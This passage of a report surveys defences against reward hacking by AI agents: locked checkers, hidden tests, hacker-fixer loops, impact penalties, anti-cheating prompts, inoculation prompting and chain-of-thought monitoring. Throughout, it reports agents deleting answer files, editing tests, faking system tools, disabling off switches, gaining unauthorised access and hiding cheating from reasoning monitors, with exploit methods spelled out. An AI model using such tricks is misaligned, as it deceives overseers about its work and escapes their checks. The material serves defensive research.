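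These options all aim to ensure that no permitted sequence of actions can change what the checker compares or reads, apart from the agent's own work. In the formula score = C(M(y), r), the agent may change the work, y, but the comparison C, the means of observation M and the reference answer r must end up exactly as the designer left them.

The condition concerns sequences because several permitted actions can together produce a forbidden result. An agent without a delete command can still write and run a program that deletes a file. One of GenProg's variants deleted the reference answers this way. A filter that inspects the agent's commands one at a time will miss this. File permissions work better because the operating system applies them to every program the agent starts.

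Even if an environment meets the condition, the agent may be able to copy the answer, since reading a file changes nothing. The designer therefore also has to make sure the agent can't read anything that reveals the answer.

### A program that must match a stored output

Suppose that an agent has to write a program called solve.py. Its folder also holds expected.txt, which contains the correct output, and check.py, which loads solve.py, runs it and compares the result with expected.txt. Like GenProg's tests, check.py counts a missing file as a match. The table shows which shortcuts each restriction would block if the designer used it alone:

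| Shortcut | No delete command | Write commands only on solve.py | Read-only answer | Hidden answer | Separate checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes expected.txt with the delete command | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
| Agent overwrites expected.txt | Open | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
| solve.py deletes expected.txt while the checker runs it | Open | Open | Blocked | Open | Open |
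| Agent copies the answer into solve.py | Open | Open | Open | Blocked | Open |
| Agent edits check.py to report a match | Open | Blocked | Open | Open | Blocked |
| solve.py returns an object that equals everything | Open | Open | Open | Open | Blocked |

"Hidden" means that expected.txt is missing from the folder while the agent works and is put back when check.py needs it. That leaves the third shortcut open, because solve.py runs while the file is back. A separate checker alone also leaves it open if expected.txt stays in the shared folder. Together, the two measures block all six shortcuts. The checker keeps the answer where solve.py cannot reach it, runs solve.py as a separate program, and compares only the text it prints.

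Read-only protection is easy to get wrong. On Unix systems, permission to delete a file normally depends on the folder that contains it, so an agent that can change the folder can delete a read-only file inside it. An agent that owns the file can also make it writable again. The file containing the answer therefore has to belong to another account and be in a folder that the agent cannot change.

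None of these restrictions improves the test itself. If the checker always uses the same input, a program can pass by printing one memorised output, which the agent might piece together from feedback on earlier attempts. Preventing this requires testing on more inputs, including some the agent has not seen.

Restrictions make extra tests far more useful. In the earlier example, a search with 11 tests had only a 1 percent chance of finding the real solution first, because a deletion passed all of them. Blocking every deletion raises that chance to 84 percent, while blocking nine in ten raises it only to 9 percent. If the designer blocks every deletion but uses only one test, the chance is 0.5 percent.

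### Locking the scorer and hiding the data

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested two of these restrictions separately and together. Agents had to improve a small machine-learning system by editing its code. The three tasks were to predict credit risk, classify images and judge the sentiment of short texts. Each agent's folder contained the script that computed the score, as well as the test data, which the system was not supposed to see during training.

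The researchers ran each task in four environments. One had no restrictions. Another computed the score with a clean copy of the script stored outside the folder. A third blocked reading the test data during training, and the last did both. In every run, a scripted attacker tried to falsify the score and to train on the test data.

Using the clean copy stopped every attempt to falsify the score but none of the attempts to train on the test data. Refusing the reads did the reverse. Only the environment with both restrictions stopped both attacks, and it did so in all 240 runs.

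Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents that were not told to cheat. These agents tampered with the scoring in half of their runs but never tried to read the test data during training, so the clean copy alone was enough to stop them. That rate may be a poor guide to agents in general. It was the same for both language models, and the researchers used two agent designs, so one design may have edited the scoring code in every run and the other in none. Both models were also small and well behind current ones.

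For these agents, the median run took 25 to 31 percent longer when a clean copy computed the score. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the two restrictions together added only about 2 percent to the run time.

### Read-only and hidden tests

*ImpossibleBench* made a similar comparison with much stronger models on its impossible tasks from SWE-bench. Some agents could read and edit the tests, some could only read them, and some could not see them. In the read-only version, the scoring system undid any changes to the tests before running them.

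Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero. The few remaining passes mostly seemed to come from programs general enough to handle unexpected tests. But the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable SWE-bench tasks when they could not see the tests. A bug report often leaves out details that a programmer could learn from a test, such as the exact wording of an error message.

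Read-only tests restored performance on the original tasks and still kept edits to the tests from having any effect. They worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by changing tests. If the model does not switch to another way of cheating, read-only tests should lower its cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 50 percent to about 10 percent. They did not stop methods that leave the tests unchanged, such as writing code that special-cases the tests or returning objects that compare equal to everything.

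### Four measures in the Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman measured the effect of environment hardening on tasks that agents could complete honestly. The ordinary version of the benchmark copied common practice, with scoring scripts and other information about the task stored near the files the agent was using. The hardened version added four measures, which Thaman also tested one at a time:

| Measure | What it changed | Exploit rate |
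|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.5% |
| Randomised outputs | File names varied, or intermediate files carried a code that later steps had to reproduce | 5.2% |
| Step verification | The checker confirmed intermediate results, for example by recomputing them | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | The agent could see only the files it needed | 4.1% |
| Hardened boundaries | The checker ran outside the agent's sandbox, with protected files, and rejected badly formed answers | 3.8% |
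| All four | – | 0.8% |

Together, the measures cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 percent in relative terms. They did not noticeably hinder honest work. Agents completed 83.2 percent of tasks in the ordinary version and 82.8 percent in the hardened one, a difference well within the range of chance.

Each measure on its own removed less than half of the exploits. The separate reductions add up to 8.5 points, more than the 6.5 points that could be removed, so some measures must have blocked the same exploits.

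The file restrictions left the agent with only three folders: a read-only folder with the current task, a folder for its answers, and a scratch folder that the checker ignored. When Thaman removed the folder of grader data from which o3 had copied its answers, o3 solved the same task honestly.

### A cleaning robot that could hide the dirt

An experiment by Osei includes a mathematical guarantee about what a restriction would achieve. A simulated robot works on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and one bin. It can move in four directions, vacuum, or cover dirt with a rug, and it can carry one unit of dirt at a time. The designer wants the dirt in the bin, but the robot's reward is the number of squares that don't look dirty to a cheap sensor, plus some potential-based shaping.

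After 500 training attempts of 40 steps each, a reinforcement-learning agent covered two patches of dirt and put nothing in the bin. Removing the cover action would stop this, but the agent could still get credit without ever reaching the bin, because vacuumed dirt disappears from its square immediately.

Osei proves that in every attempt, whatever the robot does,

gain on the sensor = dirt delivered + gaming events

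A gaming event is either covering a patch or ending the attempt with undelivered dirt. In the proof, each patch that stops looking dirty adds one to the left-hand side. It also adds exactly one to the right-hand side, because the robot must have covered it, delivered it or kept it.

If a restriction limits gaming events to K per attempt, the dirt delivered must be at least the sensor gain minus K. Removing the cover action gives K = 1, because the robot can carry only one unit when time runs out. The sensor could then overstate the robot's work by at most one patch. This is a strong guarantee against overstatement, but it does not ensure that the robot cleans anything, since a robot that never moves also satisfies it.

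Osei did not train an agent under such a limit. The agent in the experiment could still cover dirt, but it lost 2 points for each gaming event. It also learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which supplied half the examples in each round of training. After 800 attempts, it covered no dirt and delivered two of the four units.

The one remaining gaming event must have been undelivered dirt, although the paper's discussion describes the final behaviour as free of abandonment. The paper also reports that both agents started from the same layout and ended with the same sensor reading but had different gains, which cannot all be true.

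The demonstrations may have mattered as much as the penalty. In an earlier version, the software gradually overwrote them, and the agent drifted back towards its old behaviour. The experiment shows that a penalty combined with demonstrations can work on one small layout, but it didn't test the effect of removing the action.

### Detecting a violation automatically

Most studies of language-model agents rely on people or other models to decide whether a run involved gaming. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid this by planting the shortcuts themselves. Their method works like this:

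1. A program called a *wrapper* sits between the agent and a text-based game, and every action passes through it.
2. The wrapper gives the agent a simulated file system, with commands to list, read, move and write files.
3. The researchers plant a known shortcut. In the word-guessing game Wordle, for example, one file contains the secret word.
4. For each shortcut, a fixed rule takes the agent's current observation and action, and returns 1 if the action uses the shortcut and 0 otherwise. Reading the file with the secret word returns 1.

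The other planted shortcuts include bugs in the game's code, such as one that lets the agent place a larger disk on a smaller one in the Tower of Hanoi. In two-player games, the agent can read its opponent's instructions or add text to what its opponent sees.

Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 games, with three games in a row per run. Models used a shortcut in 17.2 percent of runs, averaged over the four kinds of shortcut. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average (8.5 percent) and Grok 4.1 Fast the highest (28.5 percent). In a separate Wordle experiment with ten games in a row, a model that used the shortcut once nearly always used it again.

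The rule shows with certainty what the agent did, but not why. An agent might open a file out of curiosity, and a weak player might put a disk in the wrong place by mistake. Mistakes could help explain why models exploited bugs in 34.8 percent of runs, far more often than they used any other kind of shortcut. GPT-5.4-mini exploited bugs in 40 percent of runs but never used the other three kinds of shortcut.

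Such a wrapper could also block the flagged action instead of recording it, which would turn the detector into a restriction. Either way, it works only for shortcuts the designers know about, and it cannot detect an agent exploiting a bug that was already in the game.

### Looking for holes before the agent finds them

Developers can use another agent to search for unknown shortcuts. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, the models' developers used a "hack agent" to probe their coding environments before training. They tightened access after each round and repeated the process until the hack agent found no exploit in any environment.

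Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate version in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. They first asked three leading models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks and found that 323 of the tasks (16 percent) could be passed without doing the work. They then set up a loop of three agents. A *hacker* tries to pass without solving the task, a *fixer* changes the checker to reject that exploit, and a *solver* attempts the task honestly. The fixer's change takes effect only if the solver still passes. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a related loop that also checks that the task can still be completed honestly.

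Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, attack the results. The attack success rate fell from 76 percent to zero on KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics chips, and from 39 to 17 percent on Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks.

The difference probably comes from how the two benchmarks check their answers. The KernelBench tasks in the study all share one checker, so a fix for one task protects the others. The final checker for the first task consisted entirely of code written while the fixer was working on other tasks. Each Terminal Bench task has its own checks, which may have different holes.

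Letting the hacker read the checker's code exposed exploits that were hard to find otherwise. KernelBench measures speedup by dividing the running time of a reference program by that of the agent's program. The obvious way to cheat is to make the agent's program look faster, but on one task the hacker slowed down the reference program with pointless calculations, producing a reported speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without access to the checker's code found this method.

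Another problem with hardening before training is that the agent changes during training. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 256 programming environments with known weaknesses. Without protection, the model rarely exploited them in the first 50 training steps, but it did so in about two-thirds of its attempts during the last ten of the 160 steps. A search for exploits using the untrained model could easily have missed the ones that appeared later.

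Their solution is to repair environments during training. When an attempt passes in a suspicious way, such as by changing a test or reading a data file, another model proposes a patch. The patch must leave the task description and the scored tests unchanged. The patched environment must reject the exploit when the system reruns it, and still accept a reference solution and earlier honest solutions. If the suspicious attempt was honest, no patch should be able to reject it while accepting other honest solutions, so a false alarm leaves the environment unchanged.

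Over the whole of training, exploits fell from 36.9 percent of attempts to 0.06 percent, or about 25 out of 40,960. The 36.9 percent figure is probably higher than it would be for an ordinary model, because the researchers first trained theirs on 3,000 examples of hacking. The share of new tasks that the model solved at least once in eight tries rose from 21.7 to 46.7 percent. Penalising attempts flagged by the same detector reduced exploits almost as much, to 0.14 percent, but the model then solved only 38.3 percent of the new tasks.

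Lu and colleagues also built 32 environments that already had read-only tests, a separate checker and no leaked data, but only two or three tests each. Further isolation could not repair any of them. Adding tests for cases where passing programs disagreed helped, just as extra tests remove the lucky edits in the search example.

### When honest work needs the same permission

Many tasks cannot be done in a locked environment. For example, Zhong and colleagues examined a task that required agents to install a virtual display on a server and make it available at three screen resolutions. The checker ran xrandr, a standard program that lists the available resolutions. Agents replaced xrandr with a short script that printed the three expected lines.

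In the formula, this changes M. But installing a display requires permission to change system files, and xrandr is one of them. Making the whole system read-only would also have blocked the legitimate solution. The checker could instead use its own copy of xrandr, but a fix for one trick leaves others open. Agents also passed by installing empty packages with the right names and by running a dummy process that looked like the display software.

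Internet access creates the same conflict. CAISI let agents go online during SWE-bench Verified to install the software packages they needed, but this also let them look up the developers' own fixes. CAISI has since decided to run coding evaluations offline. In cybersecurity evaluations, where agents also had good reasons to consult documentation, it allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites. It warns that blocking legitimate strategies can make a model look less capable than it would be in realistic use.

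A drop in scores after an agent's access is restricted is hard to interpret. NIST reports that performance fell by about 15 percent when Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks. The company had caught models looking up answers, which probably explains much of the fall, but the block may also have removed access that was useful for honest work.

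Agents may also try to get around a restriction. Rogero describes a February 2026 report by Alibaba's Qwen language-model team, whose agents tried other commands to get around the block when the team blocked certain actions. A list of forbidden commands is especially vulnerable to this, because a general-purpose computer usually offers several ways to do the same thing. Listing what the agent may do and refusing everything else is safer, but the designer then has to foresee everything that honest work will require.

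### Restrictions that hide valid solutions

A restriction can block honest solutions that the people who wrote it did not anticipate. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved computing time by using a fixed reference solution instead of an agent as the solver. The fixer then blocked a standard function for loading custom code into a program, along with the real exploits. The reference solution did not use that function, so it still passed, and nothing in the loop revealed the mistake. A solver that tries varied approaches is more likely to reveal such errors.

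The simulated humanoid slid along on its hips after researchers removed a restriction. Dharna and colleagues explain that walking tasks usually end an attempt as soon as the robot's torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without this rule, if a robot walked well for ten seconds and then thrashed on the ground, the penalties for wasted energy would lower the total reward, and training might discourage the walking along with the thrashing.

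Batra and colleagues wanted to collect many ways of moving, sorted by the share of time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed a share of zero was impossible, since a walking robot has to put its feet down. Once they removed the height limit, the sliding robot came close to zero for both feet.

The height limit correctly rules out this way of moving if a designer wants a robot to walk upright. But Batra and colleagues were looking for every way the body could move, so for them the limit had excluded a valid answer without anyone having decided that it should.

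## Changing the reward, the instructions or the training

The height limit on walking robots ended an attempt regardless of what the robot might have gained by continuing. A designer can instead allow a damaging action but subtract reward for it, so that the agent takes it only if the reward from the task outweighs the deduction. Researchers call this deduction a *side-effect penalty* or *impact penalty*.

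*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses two tasks to show why a penalty can work better than a ban. One robot has to cross a room quickly, with a vase on the shortest path. Another has to make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would protect the vase but make the omelette impossible. A penalty of the right size protects the vase, because going through it saves very little time, and still allows the omelette, because breaking the eggs earns the full task reward.

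At each step, the agent receives

r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, and s′ is the *baseline*, a state to compare it with, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that deviation.

One simple choice of d is to charge the agent whenever it can no longer get back to the baseline. But this charges as much for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so an agent that has already done something irreversible has no reason to avoid further damage. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* instead:

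d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can still get from s to x and 0 otherwise, so d is the share of all states that the agent has made unreachable.

### Making a deletion unprofitable

Suppose an agent has to repair a program and earns 10 points if the program passes a checker. The checker compares the program's output with a file of reference answers and, like GenProg's tests, counts a missing file as a match. The program is either faulty or repaired, and the file is either present or deleted, so there are four possible states. The agent can undo its edits to the program but cannot restore the file.

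If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all four states. Deleting the file leaves only the two states without the file, so d is one half. With β set to 30, the totals are:

| Action | Reward for the task | States put out of reach | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair the program | 10 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Delete the file | 10 | 2 of 4 | 15 | −5 |

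Any β above 20 makes deletion worse than doing nothing. The method's main advantage is that the designer doesn't need to know about the fault in the checker or which file matters.

The agent could still move the file to another folder. The checker would find nothing to compare and record a pass, and the agent would incur no penalty because it could move the file back. Krakovna and colleagues also define a discounted version, in which R shrinks slightly with every step it takes to reach a state, so reversible changes incur a small penalty too. But if the repair takes a single edit, the penalty is the same for the repair as for moving the file, whatever the value of β. The same problem arises with a chess position, a test or a clock function, all of which an agent can change and later restore. The penalty is therefore better suited to preventing destruction than to preventing tampering in general.

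Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost opportunities in a different way. They give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions that have nothing to do with its task, and penalise any action that changes how well it could do on them:

penalty = λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to earn under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Spilling paint on a factory floor makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including some that the designer cares about but forgot to specify.

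In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards at random, so the rewards contained no information about crates, vases or people. Five of them were enough to produce cautious behaviour. The researchers see this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal is closely linked to the ability to achieve others.

### What to compare the world with

The choice of baseline can introduce new misbehaviour. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines, each of which has an obvious appeal.

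Both measures described above first compared the world with its state when the agent started. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so agents with either measure took the dish off the belt. They could have reached the goal just as fast without interfering.

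Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But when the task is to prevent something, this comparison penalizes the agent for preventing it. An agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it could fall and break. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation at every later step. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

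The third option, the *stepwise* baseline, compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. With this baseline, both relative reachability and the auxiliary rewards led to the desired behaviour in the sushi and vase tests, and in a third test where the agent had to push a box without trapping it in a corner.

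A stepwise comparison can miss delayed damage. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The software therefore has to simulate what would follow from each choice. In a test by Turner and colleagues, an agent that did not look far enough ahead disabled its own off switch, because the shutdown it was preventing was more than one step away.

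Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe a case where an agent should undo an earlier action. The agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the impact penalty uses a stepwise baseline and a simulation of the future, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door and gets no offsetting reward for closing it. Lindner and colleagues conclude that none of the existing baselines permits useful corrections while preventing the agent from undoing its own task.

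Doing nothing isn't always safe either. An agent driving a car along a winding road will crash if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash too.

### Penalising useful changes

Most tasks require changing something, so a general penalty on change works against them. Krakovna and colleagues mention an agent that has to remove a computer virus without unnecessarily deleting files. Removing the virus may itself require permanently deleting files, and a measure that only counts unreachable states cannot distinguish the virus's files from the user's. They suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps using human feedback.

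Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller will choose a reaction that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a larger amount of oxygen. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because the controller will shut the plant down if the weight is high and release the poison if it is low.

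One response is to penalise only harmful effects. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) has the agent estimate the value of the states its action might lead to, and penalises it only when those states are worse than the stepwise baseline, so the result depends on those estimates. Lindner and colleagues warn that specifying which effects are harmful brings back the difficulty that the penalty was meant to avoid.

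Penalizing an agent only for losing options can also be dangerous, because it doesn't discourage the agent from disabling its off switch, which keeps more options open. When Krakovna and colleagues used the never-acted baseline, some agents with this penalty disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change in their options left it alone. But penalizing any change also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

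The penalty's weight, λ, is also hard to set. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the attempt, which reduced every auxiliary total to zero and so incurred a penalty of λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task. A designer might start with a high weight and lower it until the agent begins to act, but Lindner and colleagues note that the useful range can be so narrow that the next step down skips it.

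These experiments used tiny worlds because computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every state with every other. Even 100 files, each either present or deleted, have about 10³⁰ possible states.

### Penalties and labels for language-model agents

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that work for different teams and do one another favours, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. A penalty for harming the absent team reduced the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. It also reduced the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, and the success rate of the agents asking for help also fell by seven percentage points.

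In relative terms, harm fell by 45 percent and favours by only 9 percent, so most of the improvement did not come from refusing to help. The researchers also tried an automatic check that reported errors caused by earlier edits. Their results suggest that this feedback can help agents keep granting favours in safer ways. The check resembles those that human programmers already run on shared code, and it does not require a measure of distance between states.

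Another approach replaces the measure of distance with a label on each tool. In Kovalenko and Redchych's *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), the label on each tool in a simulated office shows whether it only computes, reads data, writes data or does something destructive. Sending an email counts as destructive because it can't be undone once the recipient has read it. Before using a destructive tool, the agent must propose the action and wait for the user to confirm it. Software can check compliance by replaying the agent's calls.

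The instructions stated this rule, yet Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made 94 unconfirmed deletions and sends on the main test before further training. Training on examples of good behaviour raised its success on tasks with familiar tools from 53 to 99 percent. On an online shop whose tools it had never seen, success rose from 74 to 83 percent, but the habit of asking for confirmation carried over only partly because the model had tied it to particular tool names. Putting the labels into the tool descriptions helped only a little, and training the model specifically to avoid bad actions added nothing beyond what it had learned from the good examples.

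Such labels work best when each tool performs one kind of action. A command line can read, overwrite or delete a file, so a single label for the whole tool would either require confirmation for harmless commands or allow destructive ones without it.

### Telling the agent not to cheat

An instruction is the cheapest fix of all, and its effects vary enormously. METR tried several prompts on a programming task in 2025, and Rogero reproduces the results:

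| What METR added to the prompt | Attempts with gaming |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods that the designer probably intended | 95% |
| "Please do not cheat" | 80% |
| "Please do not reward hack" | 70% |
| Researchers will use the code to fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

All five rates are multiples of 5 percent, which is consistent with METR having run each prompt 20 times. If so, 80 and 70 percent differ by only two attempts, and the table gives no good reason to prefer one wording to another. Gaming remained the usual outcome under every prompt.

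Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues got much better results by forbidding the specific exploit in each of their eight settings. For instance, they told coding agents not to hard-code test cases and customer-service agents not to share the rating link selectively. The average exploit rate fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low.

Both results can be right, partly because the instructions differed. "Do not cheat" leaves open what counts as cheating, so a model that treats a shortcut as a clever optimisation can take it without classing it as cheating. "Do not hard-code test cases" names the prohibited act. But a general request not to cheat was enough to stop most of o3's cheating at chess, perhaps because chess, unlike the task of speeding up code, has well-known rules, and overwriting the board plainly breaks them.

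The effect of forbidding an exploit also depends on the task. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' sales setting, forbidding it brought the rate close to zero. On programming problems with a wrong test, a similar instruction had much less effect. METR's result came from a single programming task, so it should be compared with those problems, not with the average over all eight settings.

The researchers warn that their results with specific instructions probably overstate what a developer could achieve. They had designed the exploits, so they knew exactly what to forbid. Developers seldom know every shortcut beforehand, and they could often remove the ones they do know about by hardening the environment.

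### Offering a way to give up

An agent given an impossible task needs an honest alternative to failing. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured the effect of offering one in the three settings that no model could complete honestly. On the programming problems, models could use the command to withdraw. In the data-entry setting, where one task file was empty, they could skip any task they could not complete and finish the others.

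Exploit rates fell sharply for models from OpenAI and xAI but stayed about the same or rose slightly for the rest. In data entry, the offer worked for nearly every model, reducing Grok 4's rate to 7 percent and every other model's to below 3 percent. It worked less well on the programming problems.

The difference may come from how easy it is to recognise that a task is impossible. A model can easily see that a file is empty, and it can skip that file and still submit the rest of its work. A model that fails one test out of several has to work out whether the test or its own program is wrong, and withdrawing means submitting nothing. An agent that cares about its score, or has learned to act as if it did, therefore loses much more by withdrawing than by skipping an empty file.

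### When learned cheating spreads

Prompts act on a model after training has shaped its behavior. If training rewards cheating on one kind of task, the model may also learn to misbehave on unrelated tasks.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Their experiment had three stages:

1. They took a model that had learned only to predict text and taught it about ways to cheat on coding tests, either by training it on documents that described them or by including hints in its prompt.
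2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where these tricks worked. The model learned to cheat.
3. They tested it on other kinds of misconduct, for which the training had never rewarded it.

Cheating on the coding tasks led to more misconduct elsewhere. According to Rogero's summary, deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research all became much more common. In a test where the model had to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried in 12 percent of runs to make that code less effective. It also cooperated with people who had harmful aims and sometimes planned to appear more obedient than it was.

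Further training with human feedback removed the misconduct from ordinary chats but not from more complex tasks, probably because the feedback came from chat-like conversations. A developer who tested the model only in chats would have missed the remaining misconduct.

Nothing in the coding environments rewarded sabotage, so the tendency must have come from how the model generalised. One plausible explanation is that people who cheat deliberately in the training text often behave badly in other ways too. Reinforcing the cheating may then make the model behave more like such people in general.

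The experiment shows that cheating can spread in this way, but not how often it does in ordinary development, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of the tricks and selected environments where they would work. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite a similar result from *School of reward hacks*, by Taylor and colleagues, in which models that learned to cheat on harmless tasks went on to misbehave more seriously. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also concludes from recent experiments that reward hacking generalises widely.

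Rogero also describes an episode from OpenAI's training. For over two months, models exploited an internal system for managing software, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator access. OpenAI discovered this in early July 2026, when the system crashed. It revoked the access, patched the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they attacked computers outside the company. This sequence of events doesn't prove that the earlier successes caused the later attacks. But patching an environment doesn't remove what a model has already learned from exploiting it, only the opportunity to do so again in the same way.

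### Allowing the shortcut during training

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that they could prevent much of the spread without preventing the cheating. Their method, *inoculation prompting*, changes only the prompt that the model sees during training:

1. The developer adds a line to the training prompt saying that shortcuts are acceptable in this environment.
2. The checker still rewards shortcuts, so the model learns to take them.
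3. The developer leaves the line out when people use the model.

With the added line, training rewards the model for doing something its developers have permitted, rather than something it has reason to think they would not want. By the same reasoning, forbidding a shortcut in the prompt while the checker still rewards it could make matters worse, because training would then reward the model for disobeying whenever the shortcut succeeded.

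Tan and colleagues isolate the effect with a harmless example in *Inoculation prompting* (2025). They trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, using a prompt that said the model always spoke Spanish. When they removed that instruction after training, the model answered in English but still used capitals. Because the prompt already led the model to answer in Spanish, there was less pressure during training to make Spanish a general habit. The prompt didn't mention capitals, so the model learned to use them generally.

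In the Anthropic experiment, inoculation reduced the other misconduct by 75 to 90 percent, even though the model cheated in more than 99 percent of its coding attempts by the end of training. The method therefore limits what the model learns from cheating but does not fix the coding tasks. Rogero says developers can still find exploits in their environments, because the model has no reason to hide them.

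*Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, reports that common interventions can hide misconduct behind contextual triggers instead of removing it. A model may learn that shortcuts are fine whenever its prompt resembles the one from training. It would then behave well in evaluations with an ordinary prompt, but might take shortcuts for a user who happened to write "just get the tests to pass, I don't care how".

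Experiments that seem to show inoculation working may be confounded, as Maxime Riché and nielsrolf argue in a February 2026 post, *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*. If training always uses one distinctive prompt, a model may show less of what it learned once that prompt is gone, whatever the prompt said. Comparing the inoculation prompt with an equally distinctive one that doesn't mention shortcuts would help show whether the effect comes from the prompt's content or only from its distinctiveness. Rogero reports that nobody understands well why the method works, and that its developers recommend it as one safeguard among several.

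### Penalising what the agent writes

Developers can search a model's written reasoning for plans to cheat. OpenAI's 2025 study of agents that cheated on their tests did this automatically. In *CoT Monitoring*, its researchers report that GPT-4o, an older model with a simple prompt, was very effective at spotting reward hacking in the reasoning of a more advanced one. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a common name for written reasoning.)

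An obvious next step is to subtract points whenever the monitor finds such a plan. Suppose that passing the tests earns 10 points, a flagged plan costs 8, and an honest attempt passes 30 percent of the time:

| What the agent does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 3 | 3 |
| Takes a shortcut and discusses it | 10 | 2 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 10 | 10 |

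With the penalty, honest work gets more reward than open cheating, but undisclosed cheating still gets more than either. Training therefore pushes the model towards whichever alternative to open cheating it discovers first, and a model that already cheats may only need to leave out the sentence admitting it.

OpenAI's researchers used a monitor to penalise agents during training for reasoning about cheating. They found that a little of this pressure improved the agents' behaviour. With more of it, the agents continued to cheat but stopped revealing their plans in their reasoning, which made the monitor much less useful.

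Google saw the same effect when it mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning in one training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

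The drop in open discussion overstates any improvement. If both percentages are shares of all the shortcuts taken, then for every 100 shortcuts before the penalty, 89 were open and 11 were silent. Afterwards, about 35 would have been open and 20 silent. A developer relying on the reasoning would have seen a fall of 61 percent when the total fell by about 45 percent, and would have had nearly twice as many silent shortcuts to find by other means.

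Both companies found an effect in the same direction, although OpenAI applied the pressure deliberately and Google did not. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not prevent this effect. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers in the MATS training programme penalised small test models only for mentioning in their final answers that they had cheated. The models also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning, which was not penalised.

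In all three experiments, the penalty depended on what the model wrote about the shortcut. A penalty can also depend on what the agent did, such as changing a test file, so that the agent can't avoid it by not mentioning the shortcut. Lu and colleagues' penalty for suspicious actions nearly eliminated exploits, although their detector had the advantage that the environments' weaknesses were known. Alibaba's Qwen team reported in June 2026 that monitoring and penalising specific patterns of activity during training reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.
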